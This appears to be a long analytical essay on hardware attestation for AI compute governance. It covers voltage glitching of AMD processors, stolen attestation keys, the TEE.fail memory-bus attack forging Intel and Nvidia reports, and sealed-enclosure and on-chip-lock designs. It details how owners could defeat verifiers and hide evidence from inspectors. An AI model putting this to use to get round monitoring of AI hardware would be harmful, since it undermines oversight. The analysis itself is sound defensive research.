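A detector that fails to prevent an attack might still leave a record of it for an inspector. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that the detector notices any given attempt with probability d, and that all of these events are independent. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the detector has noticed anything is roughly

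p / (p + d)

If 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a detector that detects 1 attempt in 1,000 will miss about 9% of attacks entirely, and one that detects 1 in 100 will miss about 1%. An inspector would probably find a record on the chip if the chip saved it before restarting and the owner could not erase it.

Detectors work best against attacks that rarely succeed, which a serious attacker would try to avoid. The finished Tegra X2 attack worked within seconds. An attacker could develop the attack by trial and error on spare chips that no inspector would examine, then make only a few attempts on the registered ones. The calculation also does not apply to methods that never trigger the detector, such as the laser and electromagnetic faults on the RP2350. A detector sensitive enough to be useful may also record ordinary power disturbances, which the inspector would need to distinguish from cheating.

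### From a failed boot check to a forged report

In all three cases, an attacker with physical access got the device to run code its maker had not approved. On the Xbox One and the Tegra X2, the attacker gained control in the boot ROM, early enough in principle to falsify the measurements of everything that starts later.

To forge a report, an attacker also needs a signature. Controlling the start-up does not automatically give the attacker the attestation key, because a separate circuit may hold the key and sign only measurements it has made itself. In other designs, the code that the attacker has replaced also handles the key. Each product has to be examined to find out which case applies. On AMD's server processors, researchers have used a glitch to forge attestation reports.

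The RP2350 contest came closer to stealing a key. Its target was a secret in protected memory, where a designer might well keep an attestation key. The contest secret was not used for attestation, so extracting it deceived nobody. But a product that kept its attestation key in the same memory would have to take those results seriously.

These three attacks don't show that every chip is equally easy to glitch. Researchers usually present the attacks that worked, so three successes are little evidence of how many other attempts failed. Larger chips may be harder or easier to attack. Bittner and colleagues note that an attacker can have difficulty finding the right power supply on a chip with several, but also that complex power systems and high power consumption make a chip harder to protect.

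How long a product survives is also an uncertain guide to its strength. The YouTuber Modern Vintage Gamer, cited by Kotaku, suggests that few people had a reason to attack the Xbox One because Microsoft had let them run their own software in a developer mode since 2016. By contrast, people attacking the RP2350 were competing for a cash prize, and they produced four winning attacks in less than five months. Microsoft's stronger design must explain some of that difference, but the number of skilled people trying probably explains some of it too.

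## AMD server processors: from a glitched boot to forged attestation reports

In 2021 Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues in Berlin used glitching to steal the keys with which AMD's server processors sign attestation reports. Their attack, described in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, the three processor generations that then supported SEV, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines.

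Nvidia's confidential GPUs can rely on an AMD server processor to attest to the program and the weights, so an owner with a stolen AMD key could lie about which model a server full of these GPUs was running.

### What the Secure Processor signs

Each of these CPUs contains a much smaller processor, the AMD Secure Processor. It has its own boot ROM, memory and firmware, starts before the main cores, and is the root of trust for the whole chip. On a server with SEV, it manages the keys that encrypt the memory of each protected virtual machine. The cloud company's hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine runs but cannot read those keys.

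The Secure Processor also signs attestation reports. In SEV-SNP, the version of SEV that arrived with Zen 3, a customer can check a virtual machine as follows:

1. Software in the virtual machine asks the Secure Processor for a report. It can add 512 bits of its own data, such as the hash of a new public key.
2. The Secure Processor adds a measurement of the virtual machine's initial state and the version numbers of the host's firmware. It signs the report with the chip's attestation key.
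3. The customer uses the chip's ID to download a certificate for that key from AMD, and checks that it leads back to AMD's root key for that generation.
4. If the signature is valid, the measurement is as expected and the firmware is recent enough, the customer sends the virtual machine its secrets, such as the key to an encrypted disk.

A program that had hashed M's weights could put the hash in the report's field for the program's own data. The report identifies the Secure Processor's firmware only by version numbers.

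### One altered server or one stolen key

The Berlin glitch made the boot ROM accept firmware that AMD had not signed. The attack did not rely on a software bug, and the equipment cost about $42. The researchers prepared a Zen 3 server for the attack in under four hours. Once they could run their own code on the Secure Processor, they used that access in two ways.

One attack altered the SEV firmware on the server itself. SEV has debugging commands that decrypt a virtual machine's memory, and the firmware is supposed to refuse them unless the customer has allowed debugging. On a Zen 2 server, the researchers installed firmware that accepted these commands regardless of the customer's choice. According to Buhren and colleagues, such a server still passes attestation, because the measurement covers the customer's virtual machine and the altered firmware does not change that measurement.

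They also extracted the secrets from which each chip derives its attestation keys. As proof, they used the keys to sign the title of their paper, and anyone can check the signatures with public keys from AMD's servers. They could have signed a false attestation report in the same way. They concluded that SEV's remote attestation on all three generations "must be considered broken".

| | Altered server | Stolen key |
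|---|---|---|
| Where the glitching happens | In the server that will cheat | Anywhere, on any suitable chip |
| How often the attacker needs a successful glitch | Each time the server starts | Once for each key |
| Which machines the attacker can lie about | That server | Any machine |
| What an inspector might find in the cheating server | Equipment attached to the circuit board | Nothing |

Buhren and colleagues acknowledge that guards and cameras in data centres make it hard to tamper with a particular server. But a cloud company's dishonest employee could more easily attack a different chip at home. Buhren told TechRadar, in *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*, that a malicious administrator "could buy the CPU somewhere" and use its keys against systems in the data centre.

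In compute governance, the owner of the servers can tamper with all of them, but altering many servers leaves a lot to hide. Each one needs glitching equipment inside it, takes longer to start, and might be opened by an inspector. Stealing a key leaves less to hide, because the owner can extract it in a laboratory, throw away the damaged board, and sign reports on an ordinary computer. The servers in the data centre can then run N without being modified, while the forged reports state that they run M.

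The random inspections Shavit proposes might catch altered servers, but a forger only needs to tamper with the chip that supplied the key, and that chip may never have been in the data centre.

### Why version numbers did not help

AMD had already tried to limit the damage from a stolen key. Originally, each chip had one fixed attestation key that nobody could revoke. In 2019 Buhren and other colleagues extracted such keys from Zen 1 chips through a flaw in the firmware. AMD could fix the flaw, but anyone who had a chip's key could keep using it. An owner could also reinstall the old firmware, steal the key and then claim to be running the new version.

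SEV-SNP therefore gives each firmware version its own key. Firmware has a security version number from 0 to 255, which AMD raises when it fixes a serious flaw. The boot ROM starts from a secret unique to the chip and hashes it repeatedly:

secret for version v = the chip's root secret, hashed 255 − v times

The firmware receives only the hashed secret, from which it derives the attestation key. Version 10 receives the root secret hashed 245 times, and version 11 receives it hashed 244 times. Someone who steals version 10's secret can hash it once more to get version 9's, but would have to reverse the hash function to get version 11's. If AMD fixes the flaw in version 11 and verifiers refuse anything older, the stolen key becomes useless. The actual formula repeats this process for several pieces of firmware.

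This protects against an owner who exploits a bug in old firmware, provided the bug does not expose the root secret. AMD has relied on version reporting for other flaws too. One was in how its CPUs check updates to their microcode, the lowest-level code that controls them. After fixing it, AMD told customers that a protected virtual machine could use its attestation report to confirm that the host had the fix.

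Glitching defeats the scheme because the version number is only a label on the firmware. Normally, AMD's signature covers both the number and the code, so nobody can put a new number on old or malicious code. Once the glitch had made the boot ROM accept unsigned firmware, the researchers could give their own code the highest possible version number. The boot ROM then supplied the secrets for that version, from which they could calculate the keys for every version below it. They did this on a Zen 3 chip, and AMD could not shut them out by releasing a new version because they could calculate its keys too.

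Five years later, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, achieved a similar result on Zen 3 servers using software alone. They installed old firmware with a flaw that AMD had fixed in 2021, and took control of the Secure Processor. Version-bound keys were supposed to make such a rollback harmless, since old firmware should receive only old secrets. But with the old firmware running, Shen and Qin could extract the root secret itself and so forge reports for the newest version.

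This is worse for the cloud companies' customers, because a malicious administrator no longer needs to open a server. It matters less to a verifier, because the suspected party already has physical access. It still makes forging cheaper, and an owner can steal keys this way without leaving marks on the circuit board.

### Keys tied to the firmware itself

Buhren and colleagues propose replacing the version number with a hash of the firmware, as in DICE. If an attacker glitched the boot ROM into accepting malicious firmware, that firmware would get a different secret than the genuine firmware does, whatever its version number. It could still derive a key and sign reports, but AMD would never have certified that key, so a verifier would reject the reports and the altered server would fail attestation.

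The attacker would then also need, for example, a second glitch to make the boot ROM record the wrong hash. The Xbox One attack needed two successful glitches in one start-up, so this would be a real obstacle but perhaps not an impossible one. Hash-bound keys also rely on the root secret staying secret, because anyone who has it can combine it with the genuine firmware's hash to get the genuine key. Shen and Qin suggest hash-bound keys as a defence against one of their two extraction methods, but the other requires better hardware protection of the fuses that store the secret.

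AMD would lose some flexibility. Every firmware change would produce a new key, even one unrelated to security. AMD could no longer release several builds under one version number, and servers could no longer sign as an older version for customers who need that. Buhren and colleagues say they cannot fully judge how practical this design would be without knowing AMD's requirements. A regulator would probably accept these drawbacks, since it would want to examine each firmware build anyway.

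### Revoking a key and noticing its overuse

Buhren and colleagues write that SEV has no mechanism to limit the lifetime of its attestation keys. A verifier can demand newer firmware, but someone with the root secret can calculate the key for that firmware too. The verifier's remaining option is to refuse the chip altogether, which is possible in principle because each chip has an ID that stays the same when its firmware changes.

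But the verifier has to know which chip to refuse, and an owner who has taken a key from their own chip won't say so. If the verifier learns only that the attack is possible, it has to accept or refuse the whole generation of chips, the same choice as Microsoft's with the 2013 Xbox One.

A regulator with a register of chips could notice one key signing reports for too many servers, but a cloud customer probably would not, because they see only the reports on their own virtual machines and not the ones the same key signs for 500 others.

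The illegal training run in Shavit's calculation would occupy about 475 eight-GPU servers. If the regulator expected a different key from each, the owner would need to steal 475 keys. Preparing the Zen 3 server took roughly half a working day. At that rate per chip, one person would need about 11 months to extract the keys, and five people would need about ten weeks. The register would make cheating more expensive and increase the number of people who knew about it and might reveal it. A government could still afford to do it, and each server would then appear to sign its reports with its own key.

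Some cloud arrangements make overuse harder to see. Shen and Qin explain that cloud companies can load their own signing keys onto AMD chips instead of using the chip's built-in key. A regulator that wanted to count machines would have to require a separate key for each chip.

Many keys could also leak without glitching. A Zen 3 chip's key depends on three version numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the chip has about 16.8 million possible keys. AMD's server supplies certificates for them on request, so AMD probably keeps a copy of each chip's secret and calculates each key when someone requests its certificate. Anyone who obtained those copies could forge reports without touching a chip. Rival states would have to consider whether AMD, or a government with power over AMD, might forge reports this way.

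### The same weakness in consumer processors

Three members of the Berlin team also contributed to an attack on AMD's consumer processors. Many PCs have no separate TPM chip, and on AMD machines the Secure Processor often runs the TPM as firmware instead. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) used glitching to extract a secret unique to each chip, and with it decrypted everything the TPM had stored. They tested a Lenovo laptop and two desktop processors, from the Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. The equipment cost less than $200, and after some practice they needed two to three hours with a new device.

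They demonstrated the attack on BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. By default BitLocker relies on the TPM alone, and in that setup they could decrypt the disk. Adding a short PIN gave little protection. A separate TPM chip limits the rate of guesses, so they estimated that finding a four-digit PIN would take about three and a half days. An attacker who had the contents of AMD's TPM could find it in half a second.

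Jacob and colleagues write that their attack exposes any key the TPM holds, which would include a key that signs boot reports. With that key, an attacker could produce a report of 33 for the example machine, whatever software it had started. The researchers did not forge a report themselves.

They also point out that the secret never changes, so an attacker could extract it before the laptop reaches its user. AI chips would therefore need tamper-evident seals before their owner first receives them. Otherwise, an owner who had a week alone with the chips could copy their keys, then let inspectors seal and register the chips, and never break a seal.

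AMD cannot fix these chips with new firmware, because the attack can extract any secret the firmware can use. Jacob and colleagues expected a fix in the next processor generation at the earliest. They noted that Intel had begun building glitch detectors into its equivalent of the Secure Processor, but they did not test them.

### AMD's response and the newer generations

AMD has responded to most of this work by saying that it does not promise its products will withstand physical attacks. It acknowledged the 2021 findings but gave the researchers no official statement. According to Techzine's *AMD’s Secure Encrypted Virtualization is not so secure after all*, a spokesperson stressed that nobody could carry out the attack remotely. The glitch does require physical access, but the attacker can then use the stolen key from anywhere.

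AMD took a similar position on the consumer processors in 2023. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit*, it called physical attacks "typically outside the scope" of its security protections, but said it was working on hardware defences for future products. Its bulletin, *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, nevertheless rates the vulnerability high severity and lists all three generations as affected.

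AMD has released updates for one physical attack but declined to fix another. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no fix for an attack on the server's memory, because the attack is outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces updates, released in December 2025, for a different physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the Secure Processor in Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. AMD describes the updates as an extra layer of defence. Its summary does not say whether the attack involved glitching.

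The physical-access argument does not apply to Shen and Qin's attack, which needs only software. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD says that it fixed the initial flaw in 2021 and that current firmware is not affected. When Shen and Qin reported that the flaw gave access to the root secret, AMD replied that its expert did not think any action was necessary, since the attack depended on the earlier flaw. That answer is adequate for owners who want to keep their firmware up to date, but an owner who wants to cheat can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret, and then restore the current version before anyone checks.

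Less is known about glitching on the newer generations. In August 2025 AMD responded to a report that researchers had glitched the Secure Processor in the Ryzen 8600G, a Zen 4 desktop processor. According to Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* (2025), AMD said the glitch could enable the faulTPM attack, and again placed it outside its threat model. At least some Zen 4 chips are therefore still vulnerable to glitching, but nobody appears to have published an attestation key stolen this way from a Zen 4 server processor.

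In a second notice from the same day, about glitching on a Zen 2 server processor, AMD said that integrity checks inside its newer server CPUs may deter such attacks (summarised in Vulners' *Voltage Fault Injection on SEV Virtual Machines*, 2025). This does not establish how often the checks fail, and the RP2350's detectors also caught many glitches, yet an attack remained practical.

No glitching attack on Zen 5 appears to have been published as of December 2026. Mondoo's *CVE 2025 54510* describes a flaw in the Secure Processor's firmware on some Zen 5 products that could let an administrator compromise a protected virtual machine, but it does not involve glitching. Attackers may have less reason to glitch these newer processors, because researchers have found ways to undermine their protections by tapping the traffic between the CPU and its memory.

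## TEE.fail: forged reports on current servers and Nvidia GPUs

In October 2025 Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which describes an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The paper puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. Earlier work had cited about $170,000 for a comparable set-up.

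The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with the status "UpToDate", the highest that Intel's verification gives. With such a key they could sign any report for TDX or for SGX, an Intel TEE that protects part of a program. An engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, writes in the 2026 post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that the researchers also forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at the highest level of trust. The engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes.

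In the earlier example, the register ends at 57 when the machine runs M. An owner with one of these keys could run N on an unprotected server and sign a report that the register ended at 57.

### Why a better boot process would not help

TEE.fail does not use glitching. The processor makes no errors, the boot ROM still rejects unsigned firmware, and every measurement is accurate, so even a perfect glitch detector would not detect the attack.

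Binding keys to a hash of the firmware, as Buhren and colleagues proposed for AMD's processors, would not help either, because in TEE.fail the attacker learns the key while the genuine firmware is using it.

Security updates help only briefly. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that attestation keys change with every such update, so a verifier who insists on the latest version will eventually reject a stolen key. But the owner can install the update and extract the new key in the same way. The underlying weakness is that the processor's memory encryption always produces the same encrypted text for the same data in the same place, which reveals enough to recover a key. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change this with an update to existing processors.

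On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from ordinary encryption software inside a protected virtual machine, but they do not report forging an AMD attestation. Intel's attestation keys pass through the server's main memory, while AMD's Secure Processor has its own memory.

That could still be enough to deceive a verifier. In *Attestable Audits*, a measured program signs each answer to show that the approved model produced it. If such a program ran on one of these AMD servers, the owner could leave the program unmodified, let the chip sign an accurate report about it, and copy the key the program uses to sign answers. The owner could then use that key to sign N's answers so that they appear to come from M.

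Chuang and colleagues similarly argue that even if Intel protected its attestation keys perfectly, an attacker could target the secrets of whichever program was running. The researchers did this to Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts private. All the computers that validate Secret's transactions share one master key, so extracting a private key from a single machine was enough to expose the whole network.

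### A GPU report from another computer

The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU work with no TEE protection. They did this with two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that gives users access to a language model. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer, which worked because the report was not tied to a particular protected machine.

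The attack didn't require stealing the GPU's own key. Nertney (2023) writes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that during manufacture, Nvidia destroys every copy of that key outside the chip. This protects against a leak from Nvidia, but it doesn't stop anyone from presenting a real GPU's report as though it came from somewhere else.

As of December 2026, Nvidia does not appear to have announced a fix, though two newer features might be mistaken for one. The first is Intel's composite attestation (Intel, 2026), which checks two reports together but does not establish that they came from the same server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) still describes a TDX report accompanied by a separate Nvidia report.

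The second is a newer type of connection between the CPU and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that it lets a protected virtual machine and a GPU exchange data directly over an encrypted link once they have established trust in each other. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. It is unclear whether the connection also adds the virtual machine's identity to the report that a remote verifier receives.

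Even a proper fix would help a regulator less than a cloud customer. If every GPU report identified the protected machine that the GPU was attached to, an owner could no longer borrow a report from another computer. But an owner with a stolen Intel key could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, attach a real GPU, which an AI company has plenty of, and get a real report identifying that machine. The fix would make it harder to use one GPU's report for a hundred servers, which is useful for counting chips, but the verifier still could not tell M from N.

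### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two other attacks from 2025 used similar equipment. All three need physical access to a server, where the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
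| What the device does | Reads traffic | Interferes with access to memory | Reads traffic |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Forged SGX reports | Access to protected data | Forged SGX and TDX reports, and keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap, and the TEE.fail attack extended it to newer hardware. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the two DDR4 attacks affect its third-generation Xeon server processors, while the TEE.fail attack affects the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. Replacing older servers with newer ones was therefore a possible defense against WireTap for only about a month.

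Battering RAM is the cheapest of the three. Limited physical access to a server's motherboard is enough, says Jo Van Bulck in the announcement from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. According to Intel (2025), the attacker can both read and write memory that SGX protects, so they may be able to change a program after the machine has measured it.

### Why the chipmakers won't fix it

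Intel responded that the TEE.fail research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

Nvidia's exclusion is narrower, since it covers only "sophisticated" physical attacks. In 2023, Nertney stated the goal that "Interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR memory cannot leak data or ...". (PCIe usually connects a CPU to a GPU.) TEE.fail uses an interposer on DDR memory, but Nertney leaves encryption of the server's main memory to the CPU makers, who exclude this kind of attack. A customer who had read only Nvidia's paper could reasonably have expected protection that neither Nvidia nor the CPU makers provided.

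The weakness results from a trade-off between encryption strength and memory size. Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs used stronger memory encryption, but according to Chuang and colleagues it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel wanted up to a terabyte on servers. The weights of Qwen 3.5, the model in Nvidia's speed test, would take up more than 700 times the old limit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards TEEs that run with very little overhead, even if that makes them less resistant to physical attack. A regulator might accept slower servers in exchange for better encryption, but cloud customers mostly haven't asked for that. Sakurai thinks waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

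The chipmakers have a good case when the servers are in a well-guarded data centre. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An outsider would have to get the equipment past all of that, install it on a working server and leave with the data. An employee would find this easier but would probably need help from colleagues, any of whom might reveal the attack.

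The cloud company also has little reason to attack its own servers. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a provider that did so would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, wrote in a comment quoted by the Ritual engineer that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". She also thought it was a mistake to try to remove the customer's need to trust the cloud company. In her view, the technology is meant to make it too expensive for anyone to compel the company to hand over customers' data.

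Even there, the engineer sees limits, because a government can order a cloud company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. The company might not need a physical attack to comply, since it already controls the network and the firmware around the protected machine. This matters for an agreement between states because a cloud company that is neutral towards its customers may still have to obey its own government.

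### When the guards work for the prover

Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". In compute governance, the data centre may belong to the company or state that has promised to run only M. An owner that wants to run N is not disinterested, because it would benefit from running N secretly and its reputation would suffer only if someone found out.

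The guards then work for the prover, so they would let the prover's engineers in and might keep inspectors waiting at the gate. A whistleblower could still expose the attack, but a secret state programme can choose its staff carefully, and the attack needs few of them.

The illegal training run in Shavit's calculation would occupy about 475 eight-GPU servers. If a verifier expected a different attestation key from each server, and each key took 15 minutes to extract, one person could extract them all in about 119 hours, or three working weeks. The equivalent estimate for glitching AMD's Zen 3 processors was 11 months. Three weeks is probably too low, because the 15 minutes may not include opening and reassembling the servers, but it would still be a small job for a government.

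An inspector might also find little evidence of the attack once the owner has removed the device and put ordinary memory back. The device fits between a memory module and its slot, and the processor stays untouched.

The exclusion makes more sense if an AI company rents its servers from an independent cloud company, because the AI company then has no physical access to them. A regulator could rely on the cloud company's guards as long as the cloud company had no reason to help its customer cheat. Baker and colleagues assume that a state could get its cloud companies to help an AI company cheat, so this arrangement suits a domestic regulator better than a treaty.

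### What users did next

Some blockchain networks had already tried something close to what compute governance would require. They let strangers join with a machine in any location by presenting a valid attestation report. Chuang and colleagues point out that many of these projects chose TEEs to avoid trusting the operator, although Intel and AMD designed the technology for data centres where the operator provides physical security.

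By 2026 the networks had largely stopped admitting anyone with just a valid report. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards. Secret now automatically admits machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, because Microsoft signs a statement that they are there. Anyone else must be on an approved list or be admitted by a vote.

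Most reports contain no such statement. Rezabek and colleagues write that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. The engineer describes booting Google's published firmware in a "basement lab" and getting a TDX report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a way to distinguish the two reports.

Several proposals would add the missing information:

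| Proposal | Who vouches for the machine | How |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Its owner | Signs a certificate containing the machine's unique identifier |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Does the same, for Intel, AMD and Arm processors |
| Data Center Execution Assurance, from Rezabek and colleagues | The cloud company | Certifies a TPM, whose report the verifier links to the TEE's |
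| Proof of Cloud Alliance | A group of independent organisations | Sends people to see the machine, then votes on adding it to a shared register |

In spring 2026 the engineer was still waiting for Intel to release the tools for its version. By September, Sakurai reported that Intel was shipping it with its attestation software. Sakurai's own prototype adds only a few milliseconds to each check, so speed is not an obstacle.

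The first three proposals help customers who trust the organisation that signs, but not a verifier who suspects it. If an AI company certifies that its servers are in its own data centre, the verifier learns only that the company it suspects has the servers. Sakurai says that the design does not consider attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and that the organisation is responsible for keeping them out.

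The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closest to what a regulator would need, because the people who vouch for a machine don't have to work for its owner. A regulator or a rival state could send its own witnesses. The engineer objects that visiting every processor does not scale, but a treaty that covered only large clusters might justify the expense. The harder problem is that a visit only shows where a machine was on one day, and its owner could start extracting keys the next. The alliance plans to monitor machines continuously but had not deployed this when the engineer wrote.

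A register of processor identifiers would still make cheating harder. Intel's certificates tie each attestation key to the processor it came from, so a verifier that accepts only registered processors would reject a key taken from an unregistered server. The owner would have to extract keys from the registered machines.

An owner might do that before the inspectors first arrive. Intel's processors partly address this with a factory reset that gives the machine a new identifier. According to the engineer, reports forged under the old identity no longer match the current certificates after a reset. Inspectors could watch the reset, register the new identifier and only then accept the server's reports. After that, they would need a way to prevent the owner from opening the server, or at least to detect it.

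## Sealed enclosures and on-chip locks designed to withstand the owner

Intel and AMD do not promise that their processors will withstand someone who can open the server. In 2025 researchers published two designs for protecting AI chips from attacks by their owners. One seals the chip in an enclosure with a processor that monitors it, and the other spreads thousands of small locks across the chip.

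### A processor that watches the chip

The sealed design is called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG. David Dalrymple had the original idea, and he and three co-authors describe it in the first part of a report for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*). Each AI chip would share an enclosure with its memory and a small "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, observe what the chip did, and sign claims about that activity with a secret key. It could also enforce rules set by the owner or a group of states, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

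If someone tried to break into the enclosure, a tamper-detection circuit would erase the secrets on both processors, including the signing key. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely. The chip's memory would also be inside the enclosure, so an attacker could not simply attach a device to it, as the TEE.fail researchers did with server memory.

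In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) recommend placing the guarantee processor on a path that the AI chip's data has to take, which they call an interlock. A verifier would then not need to trust the chip's own firmware, which they note an attacker could replace by glitching the signature check.

Petrie and Aarne's most practical version puts the interlock in the card that connects a server to the data centre's network, because companies other than the AI chip's designer can make that card. The interlock would have access to all traffic leaving the server through the card. It would have to read the chip's memory over another connection, and they warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify what it read.

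### Tracing an answer back to its weights

Suppose an operator has promised to run only M. Watching a single chip is not enough to verify this, because M and N both look like a long series of multiplications. In the method that Petrie and Aarne consider most promising, the operator declares each operation as the chip performs it, including which blocks of data went in and where the result went. The guarantee processor then repeats a randomly chosen part of the calculation. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving this processor about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, which has 192 main computing units. If the operator declared M's weights but used N's, almost every number in the result would be different, so even a small sample would reveal the switch.

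The declarations together form a "compute graph", a record of all the steps that led to a result. With a complete graph, a verifier could trace an answer back to a set of weights and compare their hash with the hash of the model the evaluators tested.

This might also help against the trick that Baker and colleagues could not rule out, in which the operator loads N disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose logging the size and hash of any data that enters from outside, and allowing in large amounts only after a delay or with an auditor's explanation. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes, far more than users' questions, so N would stand out. But they propose this rule for measuring training and have not tried it on disguised models.

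For training, the system has to count operations without counting any of them twice. Each guarantee processor keeps a separate total for every chip whose work has contributed to its data. When new data arrives with its own list of totals, the processor keeps the higher figure for each chip:

total for chip i = max(own total for chip i, incoming total for chip i)

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back. If the chips kept a single running count, B would return a count of 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. Listing a separate total for each chip avoids this double counting, since A has 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all. Such a list would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

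A full compute graph is much larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that 100,000 chips working together would add a gigabyte to it every second, so the guarantee processors would have to summarise it as it grew. They think developing the language for the declarations and the means of checking them would take about 20 person-years. Programs that decide whether a graph complies with a rule would take more. Operators could give detailed logs to human auditors sooner, but the auditors would see more of the operators' secrets.

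### OpenTitan and Caliptra

The guarantee processor also has to start up safely, so FlexHEG needs its own root of trust. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a hardware root of trust. Caliptra is specifically for data-centre chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides of a treaty could study such a design and then check sample chips against it.

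*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains why existing commercial designs would probably not be good enough. Chipmakers plan for less determined attackers and hurry to release products before their competitors, and buyers can't easily judge how secure a chip is.

Publishing the design helps less with the enclosure than with the processor. Engineers can formally verify much of a processor's logic, but the science of physical defences is less established, and a deliberate weakness in an enclosure might be harder to find. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build an enclosure and put one inside the other. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, so that neither would want to leave a weakness.

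Glitching remains a threat even to an open design. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have glitch protection, and suggest using three processors from different manufacturers so that two could outvote one that made an error. The enclosure would keep an attacker's tools away from the chip, but the owner would still supply its electricity, so they would add sensors for voltage glitches. The RP2350 has such detectors, but they missed enough glitches to leave an attack practical.

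### What today's enclosures can withstand

Companies already sell small cryptographic processors in enclosures that respond to tampering. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still conclude that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

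An AI chip is also harder to enclose, partly because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. The chips need repairs, too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Unless a sealed rack contained spare chips, the owner would regularly have a legitimate reason to open it.

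Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but concede that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and on how sophisticated their rules are. They expect a very high standard of physical security to take several years.

They have also given up part of Dalrymple's original idea, a device so secure that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. They write that nobody could justify that much trust in a new technology, so early devices will probably need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors will need a register of owners and locations.

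### Thousands of small locks

An owner who defeated a guarantee processor could falsify everything it reported about its chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids relying on one component by spreading up to 10,000 "security blocks" across each chip. Each block does a small but essential task, such as routing data, and stops without a licence. The licences resemble the offline ones in the RAND paper, but each is valid only for a random nonce that the block generated. The chip's owner sends the nonce to a licensing authority, which signs the licence. A block loses any unused allowance when the chip loses power.

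To use the chip without licences, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. If the blocks are independent and an attack on one succeeds with probability p, the chance of defeating n of them together is p^n. Even an attack that worked 99% of the time on a single block would defeat 1,000 of them together only about once in 23,000 attempts.

The blocks would not be fully independent, since they share a power supply and identical blocks would share any design flaw. Petrie proposes randomising the timing of their checks and mixing several kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography.

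In the main design, a block stores only the authority's public key, so it holds no secret for the owner to steal. The authority's private key would be much more valuable to a thief, who could use it to license any chip that stored the matching public key. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the private key, and giving different batches of chips different keys.

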